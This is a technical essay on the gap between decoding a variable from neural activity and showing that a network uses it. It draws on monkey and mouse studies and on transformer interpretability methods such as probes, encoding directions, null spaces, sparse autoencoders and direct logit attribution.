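# Decoding versus use in artificial neural networks whose weights are known

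## Decoding, use and what access to the weights adds

Neural decoding means predicting something about the world, or about an animal's behaviour, from recorded neural activity. For example, a researcher shows a monkey moving dots, records from a patch of its visual cortex, and fits a statistical model that predicts the direction of motion from the activity. If the model also does well on new trials, the activity carries information about direction. Researchers do the same with artificial neural networks, where this is called probing. In both fields, the researcher builds the fitted model and it is not part of the system being studied, so its success does not show that any other neuron takes the variable as input, or that behaviour would differ if the variable were missing.

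It is hard to show that a brain uses the information researchers can decode from it, because they rarely know which neurons connect to which, let alone how strongly. In an artificial network, the strength of each connection, called its weight, is a number stored in a file. Anyone with the file can calculate what input a later part of the network gets from an earlier part. This calculation can settle some of the doubts about decoding, but not all of them.

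A probe (neuroscientists say decoder) is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's internal activations, the numbers that its units produce on a given input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The vector of these weights is the probe direction. It can differ from the encoding direction, the direction in which activations move when the variable changes, because a good probe also has to cancel out noise and other variables. A variable is decodable if a probe predicts it better than a fair baseline, such as chance or the score of the same probe on shuffled labels. An encoded variable is used if changing its encoded value alone would change the later computation that produces the output. The readout is the computation that later neurons perform on the activity. It is determined by the cells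 they take input from, the weights on those inputs, and what the neurons do with the sum.

An experiment on monkeys shows how wide the gap between decoding and use can be. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded from two visual areas, MT and V4, while four macaques judged the direction of moving dots or the shape of a pattern. They recorded the firing of single cells and the local field potential, which is the summed electrical signal of a group of neighbouring cells and partly reflects the input those cells receive. They measured how well the power of this summed signal predicted the animal's choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Then they injected muscimol, a drug that stops local neurons from firing. The animals got worse at the task, so the areas matter for it. After the injection, prediction from the 70 to 150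 hertz band fell to about chance, from 0.521 to 0.501, while prediction from the 30 to 70 hertz band barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521.

Cells that do not fire pass nothing on to the rest of the brain. The lower-frequency signal went on predicting the choice anyway, from a place whose output the experimenters had switched off. (The effects are small, they come from 14 sessions, and strictly they do not prove that the same signal lay idle before the injection.)

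### Four conditions for a representation

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer into four conditions for neurons to represent a variable, in a sense that includes use. In their running example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one. The ripeness of the apple is s, the neural response is r, any other feature, such as colour, is n, and the decision is b. In the formulas, the entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, the mutual information I between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and a bar means "given".

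- Sensitivity, I(s;r) / H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s;r) / H(r), is the share of the response's own variation that ripeness accounts for.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), is high when colour explains little of the variation that remains among equally ripe apples.
- Functionality has no such formula. It holds when later processes that depend on information about ripeness get that information from r.

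Suppose half the apples are ripe, so that H(s) is 1 bit, and the response takes one of four equally common patterns, so that H(r) is 2 bits. Two of the patterns occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. Sensitivity is then 1 and specificity is one half. Invariance is 0 if colour, independently of ripeness, determines which of the two available patterns occurs, and 1 if pure noise does. A decoder for ripeness is 100 per cent accurate in either case. Leaving feedback aside, cutting every connection that leads onward from the recorded neurons would not change any of these numbers.

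So decoding gives evidence of sensitivity, but not much evidence of functionality. Pohl and colleagues point out that even for sensitivity it gives only a lower bound, since a badly chosen decoder misses information that is there. For functionality they want causal evidence. Their standard example is an experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion and found that monkeys' reports shifted toward that direction. Correlation with behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. In the apple example, activity merely spills over from r into another brain area. That area carries information about the ripeness and about the decision, but has no part in making the decision.

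Pohl and colleagues also distinguish between treating a decoder as an instrument for measuring sensitivity and treating it as a model of how the brain itself reads the activity. A more powerful instrument is better, provided it does not overfit, but a model of the brain's readout should be no more powerful than a downstream neuron. Much of the trouble with decoding probably arises when researchers use a decoder as an instrument and then describe the results as if it were a model of the brain's readout. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this move the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false.

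### Seven worries

There are several reasons why a network might not use a variable that can be decoded from it, or why an experiment might fail to show whether it does. A method that addresses one of these reasons may not address the others.

- The real readout is unknown. The researcher fits the probe's weights, and the brain's own weights on the same neurons could be quite different, or zero.
- The decoder may be more powerful than the real reader. It can then extract information that no downstream neuron could get at.
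- The probe may track a correlate. If the red apples in an experiment are the ripe ones, a probe for ripeness may be a probe for colour.
- Some paths go unrecorded. The variable may reach behaviour through neurons that nobody measured, while the measured ones only echo it.
- The information may exist in several copies. Removing one copy may then change little, even if the intact system relied on it.
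- The reader may be nonlinear. A downstream neuron may respond only to a particular combination of signals, which a linear probe does not imitate.
- The readout may change with context. The same activity can have an effect in one task or state and none in another.

Neuroscience has examples of most of these. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of visual motion from brain scans with 86 per cent accuracy in the primary visual cortex, V1, and 65 per cent in V5/MT+, the area that specializes in motion. Most cells in MT+ encode motion direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion, so the accuracies are the reverse of what one would expect. According to a likely explanation cited by Ritchie and colleagues, the scanner picks up a response bias in V1 that has little to do with how the area encodes motion. The usual precaution against overly powerful decoders is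 to allow only linear ones, on the grounds that a single neuron could do the same calculation. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear decoders are "informationally greedy" and will find almost any difference between conditions in the data.

An animal can also distinguish stimuli far less well than its neural activity would allow. According to *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex*, Stringer's group recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and found that their activity distinguished stimuli almost 100 times more finely than the animals' behaviour did.

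The largest survey of decodability in a mammal so far comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 12 laboratories that trained 139 mice on the same task, turning a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports 621,733 recorded units, some of them clusters of several neurons, across 279 brain areas. The group could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions with enough data. They could also decode the coming choice from many regions, and nearly all regions allowed them to decode whether the mouse had just received a reward. They could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision. Their decoding analysis does not separate variables that go together, such as the side of the picture and the choice, and they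 pooled recordings from many animals, mostly made with two electrode probes in the brain at a time. Newer hardware helps somewhat. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes recording 3,072 channels at once, which is still a small sample of a mouse brain.

Silencing an area looks like the obvious remedy, and here the trouble is compensation, which copies of the information elsewhere would make easier. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced the parietal area LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. At first the animals avoided choosing targets on the opposite side. In most sessions the bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by 500, although the area stayed silent throughout. Two earlier studies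 had found little or no effect of silencing LIP, and a reader might fairly have concluded that the area was irrelevant. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude instead that a null result does not rule out a causal role. They do not know what took over. (Artificial networks show a related effect, self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage.)

The last two worries concern the receiver. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) object that neuroscientists treat themselves as the receiver, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the cortex. A cell in the visual area V2 might respond only when a whole pattern of V1 cells is active, in which case no single V1 cell's firing would carry information for it. They illustrate the role of context with a thermostat. In an ordinary thermostat, the heater runs while current flows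 in the wire. If it were rewired so that each pulse of current flipped the heater's state, identical pulses would turn the heater on or off depending on whether it was already running, and measuring the wire alone would not reveal which.

### What an artificial network offers

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, explains why artificial networks are easier to reverse-engineer than brains. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network on millions of inputs, with no recording noise, and return to the same units the next day. They also have every connection and its weight. Olah stresses the weights because a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome, does not by itself show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Researchers have completed connectomes for a few small animals. In an artificial network, they can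 also switch off any unit, set it to any value, or edit a single connection. By 2021 researchers had removed the trees from computer-generated pictures by switching off units, and had stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

Access to the weights also lets everyone study the same network. Anyone who downloads the image classifier InceptionV1 will find the same car detector in the same place in the network, whereas neuroscientists who read about an interesting neuron cannot record from that neuron themselves.

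This removes the worry about unrecorded paths and makes the weights of the real readout known, but it helps less with the other worries. Olah says that reading algorithms off the weights is possible but "tricky", and that one of the hardest problems in his own work is the old one about correlates, where a unit might detect a dog's head, an ear, or something that merely tends to appear alongside dogs. In a later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he compares a network's parameters to a program compiled into machine code, which is much harder to understand than source code with comments.

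Size is part of the difficulty. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took a language model with a single layer and rewrote it so that each weight relates one word, or piece of a word, directly to another. They think no algorithmic mystery remains in it, but one of the resulting matrices has about 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can keep in mind. They also warn that a component may have a weight of zero for some job because another component already does that job. Knowing that weight exactly therefore reveals little about whether the network as a whole depends on the information.

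### Probing with the lessons of neuroscience

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, applied the neuroscientists' experience to machine learning. A set of inputs produces activations X, the researcher has features Y defined independently of the network, and a probe is the best mapping between the two within some permitted class. Most probes are decoders, which predict Y from X. An encoder predicts X from Y and measures how much of the activity the features explain. The distinction matters when two sets of features are equally decodable but only one explains most of the units' activity.

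The harder choice is how flexible the permitted class of probes should be. Each layer of a typical network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so no layer can contain information about the input that the previous one lacked. A flexible enough probe will therefore find in the first layer anything that it can find in the last. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", because the retina's activity is enough to identify an object if the decoder itself performs the recognition. Ivanova and colleagues cite two related findings from language models. Hewitt and Liang showed that an overly flexible probe can memorize random labels. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a property at random into half of the inputs of a synthetic dataset, and their probes could decode it even though it was irrelevant to the task.

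Restricting the probe to linear mappings tests whether later units could easily extract the variable. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable proxy in many cases, but note that the dendrites of real neurons compute nonlinearly, as do nearly all the steps from one layer to the next in language models. Even when the proxy is reasonable, a successful probe shows only that the network could use the variable. To test whether the network does use it, they recommend using the probe to guide an intervention. The probe identifies the pattern of activity that goes with a feature, and the researcher then removes or alters that pattern and watches the output. When they wrote, it was plausible that simpler probes pick out causally relevant patterns more often, but nobody had tested this systematically. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish how the network uses the information. If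 deleting information about parts of speech from an early layer harms the network, the processing of that information may still happen several layers later.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Elhage and colleagues describe transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that is hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. This description suits questions about use because everything one part of the model can pass to another goes through the stream.

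```
token → embedding → residual stream

residual stream → read-in weights → attention heads    → write-out weights → add to stream
residual stream → read-in weights → feed-forward units → write-out weights → add to stream
        (repeat for each layer)

residual stream → normalization → unembedding → one logit per possible next token
```

"Read" and "write" here mean only multiplication by a matrix. A component's read-in weights take its input from the stream, and its write-out weights add its output to the stream. The simplest case is a feed-forward unit, which takes the dot product of its read-in vector and the stream, passes the resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its write-out vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream. A linear probe imitates the first of these steps fairly well but leaves out the nonlinear step that follows.

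Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two separable sets of weights. One determines how strongly the current position attends to each earlier one, and the other determines what the head copies from there and how it writes the copy into the stream. Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete names split into several tokens. At the token "R", such a head attends back to an earlier " Ralph", and what it copies from there raises the score of "alph" as the next token. A variable in the stream can thus matter to a head by influencing where it attends or by being part of what it copies.

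Normalization rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before a component reads it. Its fixed parts can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor cannot, because it depends on the whole vector and so changes from token to token. A known read-in weight is therefore exact only up to that factor. The final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

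Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, multiplying an early component's output weights by a much later component's input weights gives the effective connection between them, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. For two feed-forward units at the same position, it is a single number. However, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many feed-forward units as the stream has dimensions. The network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Some connections between distant units may therefore be by-products of the overlap.

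Researchers often intervene on the running network in two ways. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction by setting it to zero or to a reference value such as its average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, such as one where the sentence has a plural subject instead of a singular one. The researcher then observes whether the output changes to match.

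## What mathematics says about reading a direction with known weights

Suppose a layer's activations form a vector h, and a later unit takes the weighted sum r·h as its input, where r is the unit's read-in vector. Moving h a distance t along a direction e changes this input to r·h + t(r·e), so the choice of direction affects the unit only through r·e. If r·e is zero, the input stays the same for every t, and so does the unit's output, even if the unit applies a nonlinear function to its input.

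The vectors of several readers can form the rows of a matrix R. The null space of R is the set of directions that R maps to zero. If R contains every reader downstream of the layer, variation within the null space cannot change the output, so the network does not use that variation, even if a probe decodes it perfectly.

A proof that a direction is unused must cover every part of the network that reads it, because any part left out may still use it. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *RST*, trained networks that compress an image into a code of 192 numbers and reconstruct the image from it. They also fixed two readouts before training. One sorts images into 20 coarse categories and depends on 19 dimensions of the code, and the other sorts them into 100 fine categories and depends on another 99. Changing the remaining 74 dimensions has no effect at all on either readout. But the part of the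 network that reconstructs the image takes in all 192 numbers, so those 74 dimensions may still affect the reconstruction.

### Why an exact zero rarely settles a case

In a transformer the list of readers is long. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless something cancels it, so R has to include the read-in weights of all later attention heads and feed-forward units, and the unembedding as well. A layer commonly has about four times as many feed-forward units as the stream has dimensions, and the unembedding adds a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens. It takes only as many vectors as there are dimensions to span the whole space, unless they happen to lie in a smaller one, and trained weights almost never line up so exactly. So the joint null space usually contains nothing but the zero vector, and every change in h reaches some reader. (Normalization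 adds to this, because a change that all the read-in weights map to zero still alters the scaling factor.)

The answer is then a matter of degree. A unit step along e changes the readers' inputs by the length of the vector Re, which can be compared with the same number for other directions. A singular value decomposition of R makes this comparison systematic by giving perpendicular directions, ordered from the one R amplifies most to the one it amplifies least.

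For a single reader, the usual measure of overlap is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so chance alone would produce a small nonzero overlap. The effect on the reader is t(r·e), which depends on how far the variable moves the activations as well as on the overlap. A variable that moves the activations a long way along a weakly read direction can therefore matter more than one that barely moves them along a strongly read direction. No theorem fixes how small the product must be before the variable counts as unused.

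There is some evidence that these differences of degree matter in practice. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the activations to push the output toward a concept. The study identified, for each concept and layer, the directions with the largest capacity to affect later computation, then trained linear probes restricted to the top 8 to 128 of these directions. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well as ordinary ones and steered the model much better, especially in early and middle layers. So the ordinary probes probably put much of their weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later computation.

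### Why the probe direction is the wrong vector to test

A reader with weight vector r can use the variable that a probe with weight vector p decodes even when the cosine between p and r is zero, and can fail to use it when the cosine is high. Two small examples show how. In both, a and b vary independently.

**Example 1.** The layer holds a twice, so that h = (a, b, a), and the reader has weights r = (1, 1, −1). Its output is a + b − a = b, which does not depend on a. Yet the probe (1, 0, 0) decodes a perfectly, and its cosine with r is 0.58. The encoding direction of a is (1, 0, 1), because the first and third activations both rise by one when a does. Its dot product with r is 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the output's independence of a.

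Besides (1, 0, 0), the probes (0, 0, 1) and (½, 0, ½) are also perfect, and their cosines with the reader are −0.58 and 0 respectively. The fitting method determines which probe a researcher gets. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) describe the same thing in brain scans in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. If two measurements carry the same signal, LASSO, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights, may pick one of them arbitrarily. A method that penalizes squared weights would favour (½, 0, ½) and so get this case right, but only because the activations that carry a and those that carry b do not overlap here.

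**Example 2.** Now the encodings of a and b overlap. The layer is h = (a + b, b), and the reader has weights (1, 1), so its output is a + 2b, which depends on a. The only perfect linear probe for a is (1, −1), which subtracts the second activation from the first to remove b. This probe is orthogonal to the reader, so someone who tested the probe direction would wrongly conclude that the reader does not use a. The encoding direction of a is (1, 0), and its dot product with the reader's weights is 1, which is the coefficient of a in the output.

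Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same arrangement to warn neuroscientists that a decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that contains none of the signal. In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder gives the two sensors equal and opposite weights. In another example, one channel correlates 0.83 with the label and the other 0.04, and the best classifier, which reaches 0.92, gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

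A perfect probe for a variable a must also cancel out another variable b. Its dot product must be 1 with the encoding direction of a and 0 with the encoding direction of b. The second requirement tilts the probe away from the encoding direction of a whenever the two encoding directions are not perpendicular.

Probes and encoding directions are also different kinds of object, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A probe turns a vector of activations into a score, while an encoding direction is a displacement of that vector, and the two behave differently under a change of coordinates. If we measure the second activation in Example 2 in units ten times as large, h becomes (a + b, b/10). The reader's weights must then become (1, 10) to keep the same output, and the probe's must become (1, −10) to keep the same prediction. The cosine between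 the two weight vectors changes from 0 to −0.98, though the computation is the same. The product of the reader with the encoding direction is still 1.

This can come up in transformers, where normalization includes a fixed gain for each dimension of the residual stream. Folding those gains into the read-in weights changes the cosine between a probe and a reader, but not the product of the reader and the encoding direction.

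### From probe weights to an encoding direction

Haufe and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Let w be the probe's weights and ŝ = w·h its output, and shift everything to have an average of zero. The aim is to find a vector e such that h = eŝ + noise, where the noise is the part of h that is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the data. The noise term drops out, which leaves the average of hŝ on one side and e times the average of ŝ² on the other. The average of hŝ equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So:

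```
e = Σw / (variance of ŝ)
```

Each entry of e is thus the covariance between one unit and the probe's output, up to a common scale. If a and b have variance 1, all three probes in Example 1 convert to (1, 0, 1). In Example 2, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as expected. If the activations were uncorrelated and had equal variance, e would be proportional to w and no conversion would be needed, but real recordings rarely meet that condition.

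How much the conversion helps depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up a tenth of the data and a distractor more than half. The weights of an unpenalized linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal, and penalties on the weights raised this to at most 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. A penalty that forces most weights to zero does not solve the problem either, because a probe with few nonzero weights can extract a signal spread over many channels.

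For a yes-or-no variable, a shortcut is to subtract the average activation on the "no" examples from the average on the "yes" examples. Sadeghi and Becker show why this works for the Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier. Its weights are the difference of means, d, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within each class. The conversion multiplies these weights by the total covariance, which is the sum of two parts. The within-class covariance turns the weights back into d, and the other part turns any vector into a multiple of d, so the converted vector lies exactly along d.

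Ordinary trained probes follow this closely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether an internal state from the model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer if patched into a run that had to answer at once. The converted vector and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99, but the median cosine between the probe weights and the converted vector was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The probe weights were also less stable. When Mehrafarin and Konstas retrained each probe on different subsets of the questions, the two least similar versions of its weights had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the converted vectors. Much of the agreement between the converted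 vector and the difference of means follows from the algebra, so the distance of the probe weights from both is more informative.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the difference shows up in behaviour. They built a continuous range of directions, from one adjusted for covariance, as a good probe is, to the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models at ten depths each, they measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model. They held the side effect on unrelated text constant so that no direction could appear stronger just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best probe was not the best steering direction, which was nearer the difference of means. For sentiment, though, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, an advantage that shrank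 or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

### Where correlated variables still mislead

The conversion relies on covariance, so it cannot by itself separate a variable from others correlated with it. Let h = (a, c), where a is the ripeness of an apple and c its redness, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The reader has weights (0, 1), so it depends only on redness. The probe (1, 0) decodes ripeness perfectly, but the conversion turns it into (1, 0.8) because redness tends to rise with ripeness. The reader then appears to depend on ripeness with a strength of 0.8. In this case the raw probe weights would have correctly given zero.

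If the researcher has also trained a probe for redness, the full version of the formula, E = ΣWS⁻¹, separates redness from ripeness. The columns of W are the probes, and S is the covariance matrix of their outputs. Multiplying by S⁻¹ removes what the two variables share and gives (1, 0) for ripeness and (0, 1) for redness. But this works only for correlates the researcher has measured, and only if the correlation is not perfect.

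Haufe and colleagues add that data analysis cannot distinguish processes that naturally vary together from processes that vary together because of how the experimenter chose the stimuli. With an artificial network, it is safer to construct inputs in which the two processes vary separately, which also fits the definition of use better.

If a poor probe's output contains leftover noise, the conversion gives the noise's pattern along with the variable's, so Haufe and colleagues suggest checking a probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Kriegeskorte and Douglas go further and suggest interpreting only the accuracy, not the probe's weights. This is sound advice for finding out whether information is present, but a probe's accuracy does not depend on the reader's weights.

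### Rotating a code

Rotating a code can change what a fixed reader computes from it without changing how well a refitted probe can decode it. Suppose a code h is multiplied by an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. If a probe p is rotated in the same way, then (Qp)·(Qh) = p·h, so the rotated probe does exactly as well on the rotated code as p did on h. A reader with fixed weights r now computes r·(Qh), which may differ from r·h. For example, in two dimensions, a reader with weights (1, 0) outputs a when the code is (a, 0). Rotating the code by 90 degrees gives (0, a), so the reader always outputs zero, while the probe (0, 1) still recovers a exactly.

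Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for their readouts. If the readout's null space has at least as many dimensions as the code occupies, some rotation moves the whole code into it. The original readout then outputs the overall frequency of each category for every image, but a refitted readout recovers everything. Any analysis based on distances between activity patterns, such as the representational similarity analysis common in neuroscience, also gives the same result after the rotation, because rotations preserve distances.

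The algebra was checked on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. With the code as trained, the fixed readouts were right 43.84 per cent of the time on coarse categories and 33.58 per cent on fine ones. After the rotation, these figures fell to 4.81 and 1.00 per cent, about the rate of guessing among 20 and 100 categories. Rotating the readouts to match restored the original figures.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a rotation by itself, and they call the result a logical separation. But they found a less contrived mismatch between networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each network learned its own readout along with its code, and these readouts were 36.57 and 21.88 per cent accurate. When the researchers attached the readout of one network to the code of another, accuracy dropped to 5.20 and 0.94 per cent. Fitting a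 linear adapter between the two codes restored nearly all of the accuracy, but fitting a pure rotation restored less, so the codes differed by more than a rotation.

In an intact trained network, the code and its readers developed together, so they should fit each other wherever the training task required it. The rotation argument shows only that a refitted probe is no evidence of this fit, because the probe would have scored the same without it. Evidence for the fit has to come from the reader's actual weights or from an intervention.

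### Structure in the activations that the network may not use

All of this assumes that a researcher has chosen the variable, but researchers also use algorithms to search activations for variables nobody specified. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some interpretability researchers object that such methods describe the activations of one layer in isolation, so they may pick up structure in the data that the network never uses.

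A network may have two inputs, x and y, that always fall on some intricate curve in the data, yet treat them as unrelated numbers. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve, although no later computation depends on it. Real text and images contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn, and many of these will show up in the activations because activations are functions of the input. Looking at two layers together does not necessarily reveal which regularities the network uses. If the second layer only rotates the first layer's output, the curve is present in both, and a method that predicts one layer from the other will find it.

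Suppose ten units approximate the function x², and the output weights combine their activations into a single number. Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space affects the output, and the nine perpendicular to it span the null space. An algorithm that looks for the directions of greatest variance won't necessarily find the one that affects the output. Inspecting the output weights is enough to find it here, but would not be in a layer of 40,000 units that calculated 80,000 such functions in superposition. In the small case, the direction can also be found from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. But the gradient already contains the downstream weights, so this is no longer an analysis of activations alone.

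An algorithm can also divide a layer's activations into features that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four directions will tend to learn one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time instead of two. The activations alone don't show which division the later layers use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a related error in neuroscience, the feature fallacy, which is to conclude that the brain encodes a set of features because they explain brain activity well. Many other sets of features span the same space and would explain the activity equally well.

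One reply is that it is enough to intervene on the directions an algorithm has found. For the curve this seems right to me­thodical sceptics and defenders alike, since an intervention can reveal that a regularity in the data plays no causal part. It is less convincing for the choice between "red square" and "red". A direction that merely lies close to the one the network uses will also have an effect when a researcher changes it, and it is often unclear exactly what the output ought to be afterwards. (An intervention can also work through a pathway that normally lies dormant.)

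Defenders also reply that a basis people can understand is worth having even if the network divides things differently. Someone who knows how "red square" and "red circle" affect a later unit can work out the effect of "red", at least if that unit responds linearly. The critics answer that the raw activations of individual units already contain all the information, without error, and that the purpose of a better basis is to make the network's computation simple. If finding that basis takes information about later layers, then activations alone were not enough. The critics do not claim to have shown that the approach must fail. The defenders' case looks fairly strong for monitoring which concepts a model represents, but the critics have the stronger case when the goal is to determine what the model uses.

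The weights alone are not enough either. They can show precisely how a classifier separates A from B without indicating what A and B are, and the same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. Even the simple product r·e can't be computed from the weights alone, because r comes from the weights but e has to come from activations on real inputs.

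## Comparing probe directions with the unembedding

Of the components that read from the residual stream, the unembedding is the easiest to interpret, because each of its rows corresponds to a token. If a probe decodes whether a text is about the past, the unembedding's weights show which next tokens become more or less likely when the activations move along the probe's direction.

### The calculation

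1. Convert the probe's weights into an encoding direction e, with the covariance formula or a difference of means. If the model's normalization subtracts the average of the stream's entries, as the common version called LayerNorm does, subtract the average from the entries of e too.
2. Multiply each unembedding row, entry by entry, by γ, the fixed gain that the final normalization applies to each dimension.
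3. Centre the rows by subtracting their average from each one.
4. Take the dot product of e with each row and divide by σ, the number by which the final normalization divides the stream on the input in question.
5. Do the same with random directions of the same length.

```
change in the logit of token t ≈ e · [γ ⊙ (u_t − ū)] / σ
```

Here u_t is the token's original row, ū is the average row and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the same expression to measure what individual components contribute to a prediction.

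Centring matters because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Unembedding rows tend to share a common component, and without centring, a direction that lies along it seems to match nearly every token. Suppose three tokens have the rows (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0). The direction (1, 0) has a cosine above 0.99 with each of them, and a step along it adds 10 to every logit, yet the model's prediction stays the same. The centred rows are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the effect correctly comes out as zero. (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, centre the rows too, before scaling them to equal length.)

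The comparison with random directions matters because the vocabulary is so large. In a model of width 768, such as GPT-2 Small, the cosine between a random direction and any one row of the unembedding has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the largest of that many random draws is typically a little over four standard deviations from zero, at about 0.15. A best match of 0.15 is therefore not evidence that the probe direction is related to that token, even if the token suits the probe's label. With 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, the largest cosine expected by chance is about 0.07.

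That estimate wrongly treats the rows as independent and evenly spread. Related tokens have similar rows, and Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the unembedding is concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. Activations don't point in random directions either. A stricter baseline is to shuffle the probe's labels, recompute the encoding direction and repeat the comparison many times. Naming the expected tokens in advance also helps. If a researcher picks 20 past-tense verbs before looking, and their rows are roughly independent, the standard deviation of their average cosine under chance is only 0.008, so an average of 0.03 would be informative.

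Comparing a direction with the unembedding gives a score for every token, so the result includes more than the best match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined how the write-out vectors of neurons (single feed-forward units) affect logits across the whole vocabulary. One neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, evidently as years. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a third raises those of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. Neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network, but at the very end the balance shifts suddenly toward neurons that lower the logits of such a set.

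An effect can also be spread over so many tokens that none matches strongly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the model's prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies, and a list of their top tokens would not reveal this effect.

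### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Researchers also apply this calculation to a component's output, a method called direct logit attribution. The final stream is the sum of the initial embedding and everything the layers add, so each logit splits into one contribution per component.

The split holds σ fixed, but removing a component changes σ. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalized again. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the actual change. They then fine-tuned the model with a constant in place of σ, and the error in that version was zero.

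The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the results looked like successive guesses at the next token. After the text "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the guesses converged on "oregressive" in later layers.

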